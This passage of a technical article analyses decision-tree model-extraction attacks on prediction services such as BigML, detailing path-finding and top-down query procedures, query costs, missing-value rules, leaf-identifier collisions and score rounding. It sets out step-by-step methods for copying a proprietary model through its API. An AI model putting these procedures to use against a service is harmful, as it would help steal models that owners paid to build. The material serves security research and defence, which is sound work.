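At every stage, the procedure needs a threshold that divides the remaining boxes into two groups without cutting any of them. Such a threshold always exists, even if the attacker's earlier choices differed from the target's. At any stage, the remaining boxes together fill one larger box. If this larger box is sent down the target tree, some nodes may send all of it to the same child, but if it contains more than one leaf, it must eventually reach a node that divides it. That node's threshold cannot cut any of the remaining boxes, because the node sends all inputs from one leaf the same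 way. The attacker doesn't know which node this is, but a search through the candidates will find its threshold or another that works as well.

A guillotine partition, named after the paper cutter, is a division of a box that can be produced by repeated straight cuts from edge to edge. *Separable d-permutations and guillotine partitions* (2008) defines these partitions recursively and builds a binary tree with one node per cut from each. *Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests* (2018), a study of randomly grown trees, uses the term for the division that a decision tree makes.

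Researchers who train optimal decision trees face a similar problem. *Proper decision trees* (2025) starts with a list of splitting rules and finds which of them can be the root. For each feasible root, a function sorts the other rules into those that belong on its left and those on its right. The same step then builds the tree on each side. The extraction attacker has an easier task because any valid tree will do, so there is no need to compare many trees to find an optimal one.

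Researchers who attack a tree they own can check the rebuilt copy against it exactly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's equivalence check took 469 seconds on a laptop for trees with 6,003 nodes and 2,001 features.

### Why the original order may be lost

Either x = 40 or x = 60 can be the root of the example tree, and choosing x = 60 gives the equivalent tree from the first section. After either choice, every later node has only one possible threshold, so exactly two trees with one leaf per box fit the table of boxes.

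Path-finding recovers all the leaves and their boxes, but it recovers the order of the nodes only if exactly one threshold qualifies at every stage of the rebuilding. Sander and colleagues write that it can recover "the full tree structure", which is too strong as a general claim.

Leaf identifiers narrow down the possible structures much more than class labels do. McTavish and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, in which the prediction is 1 only if both are 1. Two different trees make this prediction, one testing x₁ first and the other testing x₂ first. They return the same label for all four inputs, so someone who sees only the labels cannot tell them apart.

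An attacker who sees leaf identifiers needs only two queries to tell these trees apart. If the root tests x₁, all inputs with x₁ = 0 end in the same leaf, so (0, 0) and (0, 1) return the same identifier. If the root tests x₂, they end in different leaves and return different identifiers. The rebuilding procedure gives the same answer. The leaf for x₁ = 0 contains both values of x₂, so a root split on x₂ would divide that leaf, and the root must therefore test x₁.

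The order is most ambiguous when a tree tests the same numeric feature many times, because thresholds on one feature never cut each other's intervals. With three thresholds on a single feature and no other tests, any of the three can be the root, and there are five possible trees. In general, n thresholds on one feature allow

(2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

different trees, a quantity known as the nth Catalan number. For ten thresholds, that is 16,796 trees, all with the same eleven leaves.

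These trees can differ considerably in speed. In the slowest arrangements, some inputs go through all ten tests, while a balanced tree needs at most four. An attacker who only wants predictions can choose the balanced tree, which may run faster than the original.

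## Starting at the root with incomplete inputs

Path-finding sends complete inputs, which lead to a leaf. Some services also answer incomplete queries, which leave one or more features without a value. If evaluation stops partway down the tree, the reply contains information about an internal node, and the attacker can work down from the root.

### Where evaluation stops

Missing values are common in practice. BigML's dashboard manual gives the example of a diabetes model applied to a patient whose glucose level and body mass index are known but whose blood pressure is not. If evaluation reaches a node that tests blood pressure, neither branch applies. Under BigML's "last prediction" rule, evaluation stops there and the service returns that node's prediction and confidence.

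Internal nodes have their own predictions because training records pass through them on the way to the leaves. The node's label is the most common class among those records, which also determine its confidence score. BigML's *Local Resources*, the documentation for running its models offline, gives an example with iris flowers. An input with petal length 3 and petal width 1 reaches a leaf with 47 training records, all of the species versicolor. Given only the petal length, the model assigns versicolor and virginica the same probability, 49.8%.

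Tramèr and colleagues model this behaviour as a second idealised interface, the node-identity oracle. It takes an input in which each feature has either a value or the symbol ⊥, meaning "missing", and returns the identifier of the node or leaf where evaluation stops. On BigML, the label and confidence score served as this identifier, as they did for leaves.

Here is the example tree again, with numbers for its internal nodes.

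```
1: x ≤ 40?
├─ yes: 2: y ≤ 70?
│          ├─ yes: leaf A
│          └─ no:  leaf B
└─ no:  3: x ≤ 60?
           ├─ yes: 4: y ≤ 20?
           │          ├─ yes: leaf C
           │          └─ no:  leaf D
           └─ no:  leaf E
```

In 2016, BigML's replies also contained a "fields" entry. It listed every feature that appeared in the query or on the path through the tree, including the feature that the last node tested. If evaluation stopped at an internal node, the list therefore contained exactly one feature that the attacker had not sent, which was the one that node tested. The table shows some replies for the example, with a dash for a missing value.

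| Input (x, y) | Evaluation stops at | Features in "fields" | Feature not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (–, –) | node 1 | x | x |
| (–, 50) | node 1 | x, y | x |
| (20, –) | node 2 | x, y | y |
| (50, –) | node 4 | x, y | y |
| (80, –) | leaf E | x | none |

### The attack step by step

Tramèr and colleagues call their second algorithm a top-down approach. It has four steps.

1. Send an empty input. The reply contains the root's identifier.
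2. Give one feature a value and leave out the rest. If the reply stays the same, remove that feature and try another. Only the feature that the root tests can change the reply, because without it evaluation never gets past the root. An attacker who can read the "fields" entry already knows this feature and skips the step.
3. Run a line search along this feature, with all the others still missing, to find the thresholds and the nodes on either side of them.
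4. For each of those nodes, keep a value that leads to it and repeat from step 2 with the features that are still missing. If none of them changes the reply, the node is a leaf.

The line search works as before if every node has its own identifier, because the inputs that stop at a given node also form a single interval on the line. Categorical features again take one query per value.

On the example tree, with the same midpoints and ε = 1 as in the earlier line searches, the attack runs as follows.

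| Input | What the attacker finds | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| x and y missing | the root, which tests x | 1 |
| x from 0 to 100, y missing | node 2 up to 40, node 4 up to 60, then leaf E | 14 |
| x = 40, y from 0 to 100 | leaf A up to 70, then leaf B | 9 |
| x = 60, y from 0 to 100 | leaf C up to 20, then leaf D | 9 |

The total is 33 queries. Without the "fields" entry, the attacker needs up to two more queries, one if y is the first feature tried at the root and one to confirm that setting y makes no difference at leaf E.

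### When a path returns to an earlier feature

These steps can miss part of a tree if a path tests one feature, then another, then the first one again. The path to the leaf in BigML's iris example tests petal length at 2.45, petal width at 1.75, petal length at 4.95 and petal width at 1.65. To get past the first test, the attacker has to choose a petal length. That value also decides the third test, so evaluation does not stop there and the test's other branch stays hidden.

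Tramèr and colleagues describe the recursion in a single sentence and do not discuss this case. One remedy relies on the fact that every leaf region is a box. The searches give each leaf a provisional box, such as x from 0 to 40 and y from 0 to 70 for leaf A. The attacker has already queried the corner (40, 70) and now queries the opposite corner, (0, 0). If the identifiers match, both corners lie in the same leaf region, which must also contain everything between them, so the whole provisional box belongs to one leaf.

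If the replies differ, the attacker moves from one corner to the other by changing one feature at a time. When changing a feature changes the reply, the tree tests that feature again, and a line search along it finds the hidden threshold. The attacker then continues from the nodes on both sides.

In the example, this check takes one query each for A, B, C and D. Leaf E needs none because the search along x already covered both ends of its interval. That brings the total to 37 queries. If identifiers are unique and no interval is narrower than ε, the attacker now knows that no leaf is missing.

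### Why fewer queries are enough

Path-finding from (50, 50) takes 56 queries on the same tree, even if the attacker stores every reply to avoid repeating a query. For example, it finds the threshold at x = 40 on three separate lines. The top-down attack finds that threshold only once, because it searches with y missing and the result holds for every value of y.

The difference grows with the number of features. On the tax-records tree, with 318 leaves and 31 features, path-finding runs 318 × 31 = 9,858 searches, and even a search that finds no threshold takes two queries.

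A tree with 318 leaves has at most 317 internal nodes. If no path returns to an earlier feature after testing another, the top-down attack needs at most one search per internal node. Without the "fields" entry, the attacker must also find out which feature each node tests, but this takes one query per candidate feature rather than a whole search. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, incomplete queries lowered the total number of queries for seven of eight BigML trees.

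### Leaves with the same identifier

The correctness proof for the top-down attack requires a unique identifier for every node, a stronger assumption than path-finding's, which covers only the leaves. In practice, however, the top-down attack handles identifier collisions among leaves better than path-finding does. Tramèr and colleagues were surprised that it fully extracted some trees with many such collisions.

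Suppose leaves A and E have the same label and score. A path-finding search along x at y = 50 gets the same reply at both ends and stops, so it misses both thresholds. The top-down attack omits y while searching along x, so the queries at the two ends return node 2 and leaf E. These have different identifiers, and the search finds both thresholds. The attacker reaches leaf A only later, in the search along y below node 2, where the only other leaf is B.

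The top-down attack also does not need to look up an identifier in a table to decide whether a leaf is new. The attacker knows where each leaf belongs from the values that led to it, and so keeps both B and E even if they share an identifier.

If C and D share an identifier, the attacker learns from the "fields" entry that node 4 tests y, but can't find the threshold at 20 because every value of y gets the same reply. This doesn't affect the copy's predictions, since both leaves return the same label and score.

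A collision is more serious when both ends of a search return the same reply and a different leaf lies between them, because the search then stops too early, as it does in path-finding. The attacker can at least see from the "fields" entry that the node tests this feature, and so has reason to try values in the middle of the range.

### How much of the structure the attack recovers

Incomplete inputs can sometimes reveal the order of nodes when complete inputs cannot. For example, one tree might test "x at most 50" at the root and "y at most 50" in both children, while another tests y first and then x in both children. Both trees divide the square into the same four boxes, so every complete input returns the same leaf identifier from either tree. The input (20, –), which omits y, distinguishes them because it gets past the root in the first tree but stops at the root in the second.

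This only works for the first test of each feature on a path. Evaluation stops at a node only if the input leaves out the feature that the node tests, and if an earlier node on the path tests the same feature, evaluation will already have stopped there.

Node 3 in the example is such a node. An input without x stops at node 1, and an input with x passes through both nodes 1 and 3. The attacker learns that x has thresholds at 40 and 60 but not which one is at the root.

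The confidence scores don't distinguish the two trees either. In the equivalent tree with 60 at the root, the next node tests "x at most 40". The root, the two nodes that test y, and the leaves receive the same training records in both trees, so their scores are the same. Only the second test of x would have a different score, because it receives the records with x at most 60 instead of those with x above 40, but evaluation never stops there, so the attacker never sees that score. Counting "missing" as an extra value, there are 102 × 102 = 10,404 possible inputs, and the two trees give the same reply to every one.

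The top-down attack recovers the order in which each path first tests its features. When a path tests a feature more than once, the attacker learns the thresholds but may not be able to tell their order, though this doesn't affect the copy's predictions.

### Other ways of handling missing values

The attack depends on evaluation stopping at the node that needs the missing value, but many systems handle missing values differently. DMG's *PMML 4.4.1*, a standard format for exchanging predictive models, defines several alternatives, and BigML offers some of its own.

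- Imputation fills in a value before evaluation starts. For batch predictions, BigML can replace missing numbers with the feature's mean, median, minimum or maximum, or with zero.
- A default branch sends inputs with a missing value to a child that the model's creator chose in advance.
- Combining branches means following both children and merging the predictions below them. BigML calls this the proportional strategy.

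The next table shows what happens to the example tree under each rule. The imputed values are x = 50 and y = 10, and the default branch is always "yes".

| Rule | (–, –) | (100, –) | (–, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the node | node 1 | leaf E | node 1 |
| Imputation | leaf C | leaf E | leaf D |
| Default branch | leaf A | leaf E | leaf B |
| Combine branches | A to E merged | leaf E | B, D and E merged |

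Setting y leaves the reply unchanged only under the first rule. Under the other three, setting either feature can change it, so the attacker cannot conclude that the root tests x. Imputation and default branches also always lead to a leaf, so the attacker never receives an internal node's identifier.

PMML also allows surrogate tests, which use a different feature when the first one is missing, so evaluation can get past the root even if the input omits the root's main feature. A model can also treat "missing" as a value like any other, as BigML's models do if their owner trains them with the missing splits option. Under PMML's strictest rule, the model returns no prediction when a missing feature leaves a test undecided.

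Path-finding works under all of these rules because it never leaves a feature out. On BigML, the attacker may not need path-finding, because the person requesting the prediction chooses between stopping at a node and combining branches. BigML (2018) lists this choice among its new features of January 2014.

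## What the attack costs in queries

Path-finding searches along every feature from every leaf, so its cost depends on how large the tree is and how many features it has. Tramèr and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of queries. For a tree with m leaves, d_cat categorical features with k possible values each, and d_cont numeric features with values from 0 to b, the attack takes

O(m · (d_cat · k + d_cont · m · log(b/ε)))

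queries. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors and smaller terms. It describes how the cost grows and does not give an exact count.

### Where each factor comes from

The innermost term of the formula, log₂(b/ε), is roughly the number of queries needed to bisect down to one threshold on a numeric feature. A tree with m leaves and only binary splits has m − 1 internal nodes, so a line along one feature crosses at most m − 1 thresholds, and finding them all takes at most about m · log₂(b/ε) queries. The attacker repeats this for each of the d_cont numeric features. Each categorical feature adds k queries, one per value. The attacker does all of this once in every leaf, which multiplies the total by m.

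The number of leaves, m, appears twice in the numeric part because a larger tree has more leaves to search from and each search may cross more thresholds. It appears only once in the categorical part because trying all k values takes the same number of queries however many leaves they lead to.

In a Boolean tree, every feature has two possible values. The attacker already knows the reply for the input's own value, so one query with the other value completes the search for that feature. The bound shrinks to O(m · d), where d is the total number of features.

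### Why the bound is pessimistic

The bound allows for m − 1 thresholds on every line, but a tree has only m − 1 internal nodes across all its features. If all of these nodes test income, a line along income crosses every threshold, while a line along age crosses none and requires two queries.

The shape of the leaf regions leads to a tighter limit. Of the d search lines through an input, at most one can meet the box of a leaf that does not contain that input. If the line along feature x meets the box, the input must satisfy the box's conditions on every other feature, because only x changes along that line. If the line along another feature y also met the box, the input's value of x would satisfy the box's conditions too, and the input would lie inside the box.

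The searches from one input therefore meet each of the other m − 1 leaves at most once in total, and they cross at most m − 1 thresholds between them. With numeric features only, the searches from one leaf cost at most

2d + (m − 1) · ⌈log₂(b/ε)⌉

queries, and the searches in the whole attack cost at most m times as much. Tramèr and colleagues do not make this refinement. In it, the number of features no longer multiplies the expensive part of the bound.

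The next table applies both bounds to a tree the size of the running example, with five leaves, two features, a range of 100 and ε = 1. For the published formula, it sets the constant factor to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Tree | Published formula | Refined bound on search queries |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 332 | 160 |
| Twice as many leaves | 1,329 | 670 |
| Twice as many features | 664 | 180 |
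| ε halved to 0.5 | 382 | 180 |

Doubling the number of leaves roughly quadruples the number of queries under either bound. Halving ε adds only one query per threshold, as does doubling the range. A feature that the tree never tests adds only two queries per leaf, but the published bound doubles when the number of features doubles.

Wang et al. and Sander et al. both use the published bound to compare path-finding with their own attacks. Comparing formulas overstates the number of queries path-finding can need, so measured query counts are a better guide.

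### Counting the queries on the example tree

In the earlier trace from (50, 50), the searches in the five rounds cost the following.

| Leaf explored | Queries along x | Queries along y |
|---|---|---|
| D | 14 | 9 |
| A | 14 | 9 |
| E | 14 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 70 | 38 |

The searches take 108 queries. The algorithm as written also sends one query for each of the 15 inputs it takes from the queue, to see which leaf the input reaches, so the total is 123.

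More than half of these queries repeat an earlier one. The searches along x from D, A and E all follow the line y = 50 and send the same 14 inputs. The searches along y from D and C share a line, as do those from A and B. The 15 queue inputs are also on lines that the attacker searches. An attacker who stores every reply needs only 56 queries, about 0.5% of the 10,201 inputs in the full grid.

The advantage of boundary search over trying every input grows quickly with precision. If x and y could take any multiple of 0.001, the grid would contain about ten billion inputs, but the refined bound for the searches would rise only from 160 to 360.

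Storing replies helps most when all the tree's tests are on one feature. If the attacker keeps the other features unchanged, every search along that feature follows the same line, whichever leaf it starts from, so the first search finds all the thresholds and later ones need no new queries.

### The 2016 tests on public trees

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded eight trees that users had published in BigML's public gallery. They ran both attacks locally with ε = 0.001, simulating BigML's replies. The next table gives the query counts, with queries per leaf in brackets.

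| Tree | Features | Leaves | Path-finding | Top-down attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 31 | 318 | 101,057 (318) | 29,609 (93) |
| Email Spam | 46 | 219 | 42,324 (193) | 21,808 (100) |
| Steak Survey | 12 | 193 | 3,652 (19) | 4,013 (21) |
| GSS Survey | 7 | 159 | 7,434 (47) | 2,752 (17) |
| Bitcoin Price | 7 | 155 | 31,956 (206) | 7,390 (48) |
| Email Importance | 14 | 109 | 12,888 (118) | 4,081 (37) |
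| Medical Cover | 13 | 49 | 5,966 (122) | 1,788 (36) |
| German Credit | 11 | 26 | 1,722 (66) | 1,150 (44) |

The published bound is far above these counts. If all 31 features of the tax tree were numeric with a range of 100, the bound would be about 52 million queries, roughly 500 times as many as the attack sent. The attack ran 9,858 searches on this tree, averaging about ten queries each. A search that finds even one threshold at this precision would normally take nearly twenty queries, so many of the searches probably found no threshold.

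The Bitcoin tree has half as many leaves and far fewer features, but its searches took about 29 queries each. Its internal nodes (at most 154) test only seven features, so a line along one feature is likely to cross several thresholds. The second m in the formula represents this effect.

The amount of training data affects the number of queries only through the tree it produces. The medical tree's data set has 163,065 records and the Bitcoin tree's has 1,076, yet path-finding needed over five times as many queries for the Bitcoin tree, because it has three times as many leaves. An owner can therefore spend a lot on collecting data and still end up with a tree that takes few queries to copy.

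### When a low count means failure

Steak Survey is the only tree for which path-finding sent fewer queries than the top-down attack. Path-finding's copy of this tree was also the least accurate of the eight on the uniform sample. The tree's 193 leaves share only 28 identifiers, and path-finding explores at most one leaf per identifier, so it left most of the tree unsearched.

Path-finding stopped after 3,652 queries, which is too few for a complete run unless the program reuses replies. Searching 12 features from each of 193 leaves takes 2,316 searches, or 4,632 queries even at two per search. The path-finding copy disagreed with the target on 13.6% of the uniform sample, while the top-down attack used 361 more queries and made no errors on either kind of test input.

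Sander and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they ran path-finding on a diabetes tree with 126 leaves. The attack had only class labels to tell the leaves apart, and it ended after 193 queries with a copy that matched the target on 54% of the test records. Query counts are comparable only between attacks that recover the tree equally well.

### Later runs of the same attack

Two groups have since run the 2016 code on new trees. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild it in a software container because some of its dependencies were out of date. They could not reproduce the original trees because BigML does not let users control a tree's number of nodes, so they trained new ones on BigML and attacked them without incomplete queries.

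| Tree (Wang and colleagues) | Features | Leaves | Path-finding queries | Queries per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 9 | 169 | 19 |
| Diabetes Diagnosis | 5 | 11 | 256 | 23 |
| Medical Provider Charge | 11 | 50 | 2,541 | 51 |
| Bitcoin Price | 6 | 147 | 11,460 | 78 |
| Appliances Energy Prediction | 25 | 158 | 10,342 | 65 |

The number of queries per leaf again tends to rise with the size of the tree. But the medical and Bitcoin trees took less than half as many queries as in 2016, even though their leaf counts are almost unchanged and the precision for Bitcoin was ten times finer.

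Sander and colleagues also attacked an appliances tree with 25 features, 158 leaves and a depth of 17, the same dimensions that Wang and colleagues report, but used 28,088 queries. They started with ε = 100 and halved it from one run to the next, so the precision differed. Precision alone is unlikely to explain the nearly threefold difference in query counts, because each halving adds only one query per threshold.

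The lower count looks too small to include every query that the algorithm sends. Searching 25 features from each of 158 leaves takes 7,900 queries for the ends of the ranges alone. The remaining 2,442 are about 15 per leaf, roughly enough to bisect one threshold. But the searches from a leaf find every threshold on its path, and the average path in a binary tree with 158 leaves has at least seven tests. Wang and colleagues' figures therefore probably leave out repeated queries. In the running example, leaving them out reduces the count from 123 to 56.

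Sander and colleagues also found a tree that was too large for the attack. It predicts a numerical value from CT scan data and has 235 leaves and 144 features. Path-finding exceeded their limit of one hour per run, and the best copy matched the target on only 3% of the test records. A full run would involve 33,840 searches. At two queries each, these would require 67,680 queries before the attacker had located a single threshold.

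### How long an attack takes

In the tests on downloaded trees, replies were immediate. Path-finding took less than six minutes for the largest tree, and the top-down attack took less than ten seconds for every tree. Over a network, the attacker spends most of the time waiting for replies.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the attack's query count and running time on the live BigML service. They trained a tree on the German Credit data in their own account, put it behind the prediction interface, and attacked it from a second account. Path-finding sent 1,722 queries in 1,030 seconds, and the top-down attack sent 1,150 in 631 seconds. Both recovered an exact description of the tree's paths. An attack on a Steak Survey tree took 4,013 queries and 2,088 seconds.

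BigML took about half a second to answer each query, and a bisection needs each reply before it can choose the next query. At that rate, path-finding would take about 14 hours for the tax tree, and the top-down attack about four. Amazon's service answered in about a tenth of a second, which would cut path-finding to just under three hours.

An attacker with several connections could finish sooner by searching along different features from the same leaf in parallel, since these searches do not depend on each other. The number of queries, and therefore the bill, would stay the same.

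### When copying is cheaper than paying

Suppose a customer wants N predictions at a price of p each, and extraction takes q queries at the same price. Paying for every prediction costs N · p. Extracting the tree first costs q · p, after which predictions are free. Copying is cheaper when

N > q.

The price per query cancels out, so the break-even point is the number of queries the attack needs. For the German Credit tree, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants more than 1,150 predictions has a financial reason to extract it. For the tax tree, the break-even point is 29,609 predictions with incomplete queries and 101,057 without them.

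This calculation treats the attacker's own work as free. If setting up the attack costs a fixed amount F, the condition becomes

N > q + F/p.

At Google's minimum price in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 1,150 queries for the German Credit tree would cost less than 60 cents. If the attacker's time is worth $100, F/p is 200,000, and copying the tree pays off only after about 201,000 predictions. At $5 per 1,000, the top of BigML's range, it pays off after about 21,000. For a small tree, labour can thus cost much more than the queries, and copying pays off after fewer predictions when the price per query is higher.

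These figures apply to a customer who wants to save money. A spammer who needs the copy to get past a filter might accept losing money on the queries, but the number of queries can itself be a problem. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, considers the thousands of queries in the 2016 experiments too many to be practical against a protected network. He adds that an attacker may be satisfied with a 90% accurate copy, which could take far fewer queries.

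Nguyen also points out that security teams adjust their models frequently, even daily, so an exact copy may soon be out of date. If the owner replaces the tree every month and the attacker always wants the current version, the attacker has to pay for a new extraction each month. Copying then saves money only if the attacker needs more than q predictions per month.

The price cancels out only if every query costs the same. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) suggests that owners could instead charge customers according to how much of the model they have already extracted. If the price rose as the copy became more complete, the last queries of an attack would be the most expensive, and the break-even point would move above q.

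## When several leaves give the same reply

Five of the eight trees that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had at least two leaves with the same label and confidence score, so path-finding could miss some leaves.

### Why identifiers collide

BigML calculates a leaf's confidence from two numbers: n, the number of training records in the leaf, and p, the share of those records that belong to the predicted class. It uses the lower end of the Wilson score interval, a standard range for the true share given a limited sample:

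confidence = (p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

BigML's *put some confidence in your predictions* (2012) gives two examples from a tree that predicts iris species. A node with 52 records, 48 of them versicolor, has a confidence of 81.82%. A node with three records, two of them virginica, has a confidence of 20.76%, mainly because three records are little evidence.

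The formula does not use the leaf's position in the tree or the feature values of its records. Two leaves with the same label and counts therefore return the same score, however many decimal places the service reports.

Such matches are common among pure leaves, whose records all belong to one class. With p = 1, the formula reduces to n/(n + 3.84), so every pure leaf with five records has a confidence of 56.55%. Small leaves also have few possible scores. In a two-class tree, a leaf with at most five records and a clear majority has only nine possible combinations of counts. With two labels, there are at most 18 identifiers, so in a tree with 19 such leaves, at least two must share an identifier.

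The Steak Survey tree has 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. It comes from a data set of 430 records, just over two per leaf. In the tax tree, every leaf has a different identifier, and there are about 600 records per leaf and 51 possible labels.

Two leaves of a regression tree rarely give the same reply, even when the leaves are small. The Bitcoin data set has only about seven records per leaf, but each leaf returns both a predicted price and an expected error. BigML calculates these from the prices in the leaf's records, and two groups of prices seldom give the same pair of values.

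### A collision in the example tree

Suppose leaves A and E of the example tree return the same reply, K, while B, C and D have unique identifiers. The attacker starts at (20, 50), in leaf A.

The search along x gets the reply K at both ends, from leaves A and E, so it misses leaf D between them. The attacker wrongly records a single leaf with reply K covering every x from 0 to 100. The search along y works as usual and finds B above y = 70.

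The attacker then searches from B along the line y = 100. The ends of this line return B and K, so the search continues and finds D between them. From D, a search along y finds C. But the search from C along x, at y = 20, again runs from A to E and stops immediately. The attacker also discards every queued input that reaches E, because K is already in the table. The attack ends with four entries.

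| Identifier | Recorded x | Recorded y | Correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0–100 | 0–70 | A: x 0–40, y 0–70; E: x 61–100, y 0–100 |
| B | 0–40 | 71–100 | as recorded |
| D | 41–60 | 21–100 | as recorded |
| C | 0–100 | 0–20 | x 41–60, y 0–20 |

K's box now covers all of C and most of D, but no box contains the 1,200 inputs with x above 60 and y above 70. If the attacker assigns each overlap to the box recorded first, the copy gives the wrong reply to 1,420 inputs and no reply to those 1,200. Together, these make up 25.7% of the input space.

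The attacker could have avoided the mistake in C's box without any extra queries by comparing the replies at both ends of the line with the reply to the starting input. That input, (60, 20), returned C, while both ends returned K, so there must be a threshold on each side of it. This comparison doesn't help with A, because its starting input also returns K.

The attack has a similar weakness with categorical features. If red and yellow lead to different leaves with the same reply, the attacker records both colours as permitted values of one leaf. Testing more values can't help, because the attacker has already tried them all.

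### When a collision does no harm

A collision between neighbouring leaves can be harmless. If C and D return the same reply, path-finding records them as one box, as the top-down attack does, and the copy makes no mistakes.

If D and E return the same reply, the attacker misses part of their combined region because it is L-shaped. Starting from (50, 50), the attacker records a box with x from 41 to 100 and y from 21 to 100. Every input in this box receives the shared reply, but the box leaves out the part of E where y is at most 20. When the attacker later reaches that part from C, the identifier is already in the table, so the attacker discards the input. The copy therefore has no reply for 840 inputs, or 8.2% of the space.

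### Checking the recorded conditions

Tramèr and colleagues propose a small change to the algorithm. When a query returns a known identifier, the attacker also checks whether the input satisfies the conditions recorded for that leaf. If it doesn't, the input must belong to another leaf with the same identifier, and the attacker explores that leaf as a new one.

This completely repairs the collision between D and E. The tree gives the shared reply for the input (100, 20), but that input violates the condition that y is above 20, so the attacker searches from it and records the correct box for E. The two boxes overlap, but both have the same reply.

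The check only partly solves the collision between A and E. The input (100, 100) returns K but violates the condition that y is at most 70, so the attacker explores E and fills the gap. However, A's box remains too wide, because the check does not change the line search that missed D. A recorded box that is too wide can also make the check miss a new leaf. The input (100, 50) is in E, but it satisfies all the conditions recorded for A, so the attacker would discard it.

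When overlapping boxes have different replies, the attacker can tell that something is wrong, and a query inside the overlap shows which box is too wide there. The attacker can't detect some collisions this way. For example, if A, B and E all return K, both searches from (20, 50) find the same reply at each end, so the attack stops after five queries with a single box that fills the entire space. It misses C and D, which contain 19.8% of all inputs, and the check never runs because the queue is empty.

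### Extra points on each line

The attacker can make the line search more robust by querying some points between the two ends, even if the ends return the same reply. In the example, one extra query in the middle, at x = 50, is enough for the search from A to find D and then locate both thresholds. Together with the check on recorded conditions, this recovers all five leaves correctly when A and E return the same reply. It also handles the case where B returns K too, merging A and B harmlessly into one box.

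The attacker still needs the check even with the extra point. Without the check, the attacker would record the correct box for A but discard every input in E as already known, leaving 39.6% of the space without a reply.

More generally, suppose the attacker queries points at a spacing of s and bisects between neighbours that give different replies. If every leaf on the line is at least s wide, neighbouring points have at most one border between them, so the search misses only borders between leaves with identical replies. But the number of points grows in proportion to 1/s. To guarantee this for leaves as narrow as ε, the attacker would have to try every value, which bisection was meant to avoid.

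Searching all 46 features from each of the 219 leaves in the Email Spam tree takes 10,074 searches. One extra point per search adds 10,074 queries, and nine add 90,666. The top-down attack needed only 21,808 queries in total for this tree.

Wang and colleagues suggest saving queries by moving along a feature in fixed steps before bisecting. They leave the idea for future work and warn that too large a step can skip a threshold.

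Thresholds found on other lines are a better guide to where to look. In the example, the search from B finds thresholds at x = 40 and x = 60. If the attacker then queries both values on the line y = 50, the reply at 60 reveals D. This works for any missed leaf whose upper border the attacker has already found elsewhere, however narrow the leaf is.

### Accuracy in the 2016 tests

The next table shows how often the copies in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments agreed with their targets on the test records and on the uniform sample.

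| Tree | Unique identifiers / leaves | Path-finding: test, uniform | Top-down: test, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Survey | 28 / 193 | 92.45%, 86.40% | 100%, 100% |
| Email Spam | 78 / 219 | 87.20%, 100% | 99.70%, 100% |
| Email Importance | 55 / 109 | 99.13%, 99.90% | 99.81%, 99.99% |
| GSS Survey | 113 / 159 | 99.98%, 99.61% | 100%, 99.65% |
| German Credit | 25 / 26 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
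| Tax, Medical and Bitcoin | all unique | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The two trees with the lowest share of unique identifiers had the worst path-finding copies, but the damage also depends on which leaves collide and what lies between them. The Email Importance tree has half as many unique identifiers as leaves, yet its copy agreed with the target on over 99% of both samples.

The German Credit tree has one pair of leaves with the same identifier, yet both attacks described its paths exactly. The two leaves may have been neighbours, or the attack code may have included the check on recorded conditions. The paper doesn't compare results with and without that check.

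Incomplete queries made the biggest difference for Steak Survey and Email Spam. One likely reason is that internal nodes contain more records than the leaves below them, so their confidence scores are less likely to match. In the Steak Survey tree, an average leaf has about two records, while the root has all the training records.

These results depend on the services' detailed scores. Sander and colleagues also found that path-finding could be substantially more accurate with confidence values than with plain predictions.

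### Why the two measures can disagree

The two measures differed most for path-finding's copy of the Email Spam tree, which was wrong on about one in eight test emails but on none of the 10,000 random inputs. The regions that the copy got wrong therefore probably covered less than 0.03% of the space. If they covered 0.03%, 10,000 random inputs would all miss them only about one time in twenty.

The line search may also have failed there because real records crowd into a small part of the space. Suppose three features each run from 0 to 100, but almost all real records have values below 1 on all three. A training algorithm puts most of its splits where the records are, so this corner will contain many small leaves. A line search that starts with the values 0, 50 and 100 has little chance of finding them if the replies match. Adding evenly spaced points would have the same problem.

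The Steak Survey copy did better on the test records than on the uniform sample, which suggests that many of its errors were in large regions that contain few real respondents.

Both measures can also miss mistakes because they compare only labels. In a two-class tree, the copy may assign an input to the wrong leaf and still give it the right label by chance.

### Rounding the confidence scores

A service can cause more collisions by reporting fewer decimal places. By the formula for pure leaves, 100 records give a confidence of 0.96300 and 101 records give 0.96336, so both become 0.963 when rounded to three decimals. Leaves with 1,000 and 1,001 records have confidences of 0.99617 and 0.99618, which match even when rounded to four decimals. Rounding affects small leaves less. Leaves with five and six records still differ at two decimals, with confidences of 0.57 and 0.61.

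Tramèr and colleagues repeated the top-down attack with confidence scores rounded to fewer decimals than the five BigML reported. The attacks on the tax and Email Importance trees lost no accuracy until the scores had only two decimals. For the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding the scores had no effect on the regression trees, because the predicted number alone was enough to tell every leaf apart.

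The tax tree's resistance may come from its 51 labels. It has only about six leaves per label on average, so even coarse scores can often distinguish leaves that share a label. This does not explain the result for Email Importance, which has two labels.

Rounding affects a decision tree differently from a model that an attacker extracts by solving equations. For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, probabilities rounded to two decimals still gave a much better copy than class labels alone, because a rounded probability is approximately correct and helps to estimate the model's parameters. With a tree, the attacker uses the score to identify the leaf, so if rounding gives two leaves the same score, the attacker cannot tell them apart from their replies.

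## Extraction from class labels alone

If a service drops the confidence score, each reply contains only a class. In this label-only setting, all leaves that predict the same class return the same reply, so a two-class tree has only two identifiers, however many leaves it has. Learning theorists studied this kind of access long before companies sold predictions, and they call a request for the label of a chosen input a membership query.

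### Why equal labels prove nothing

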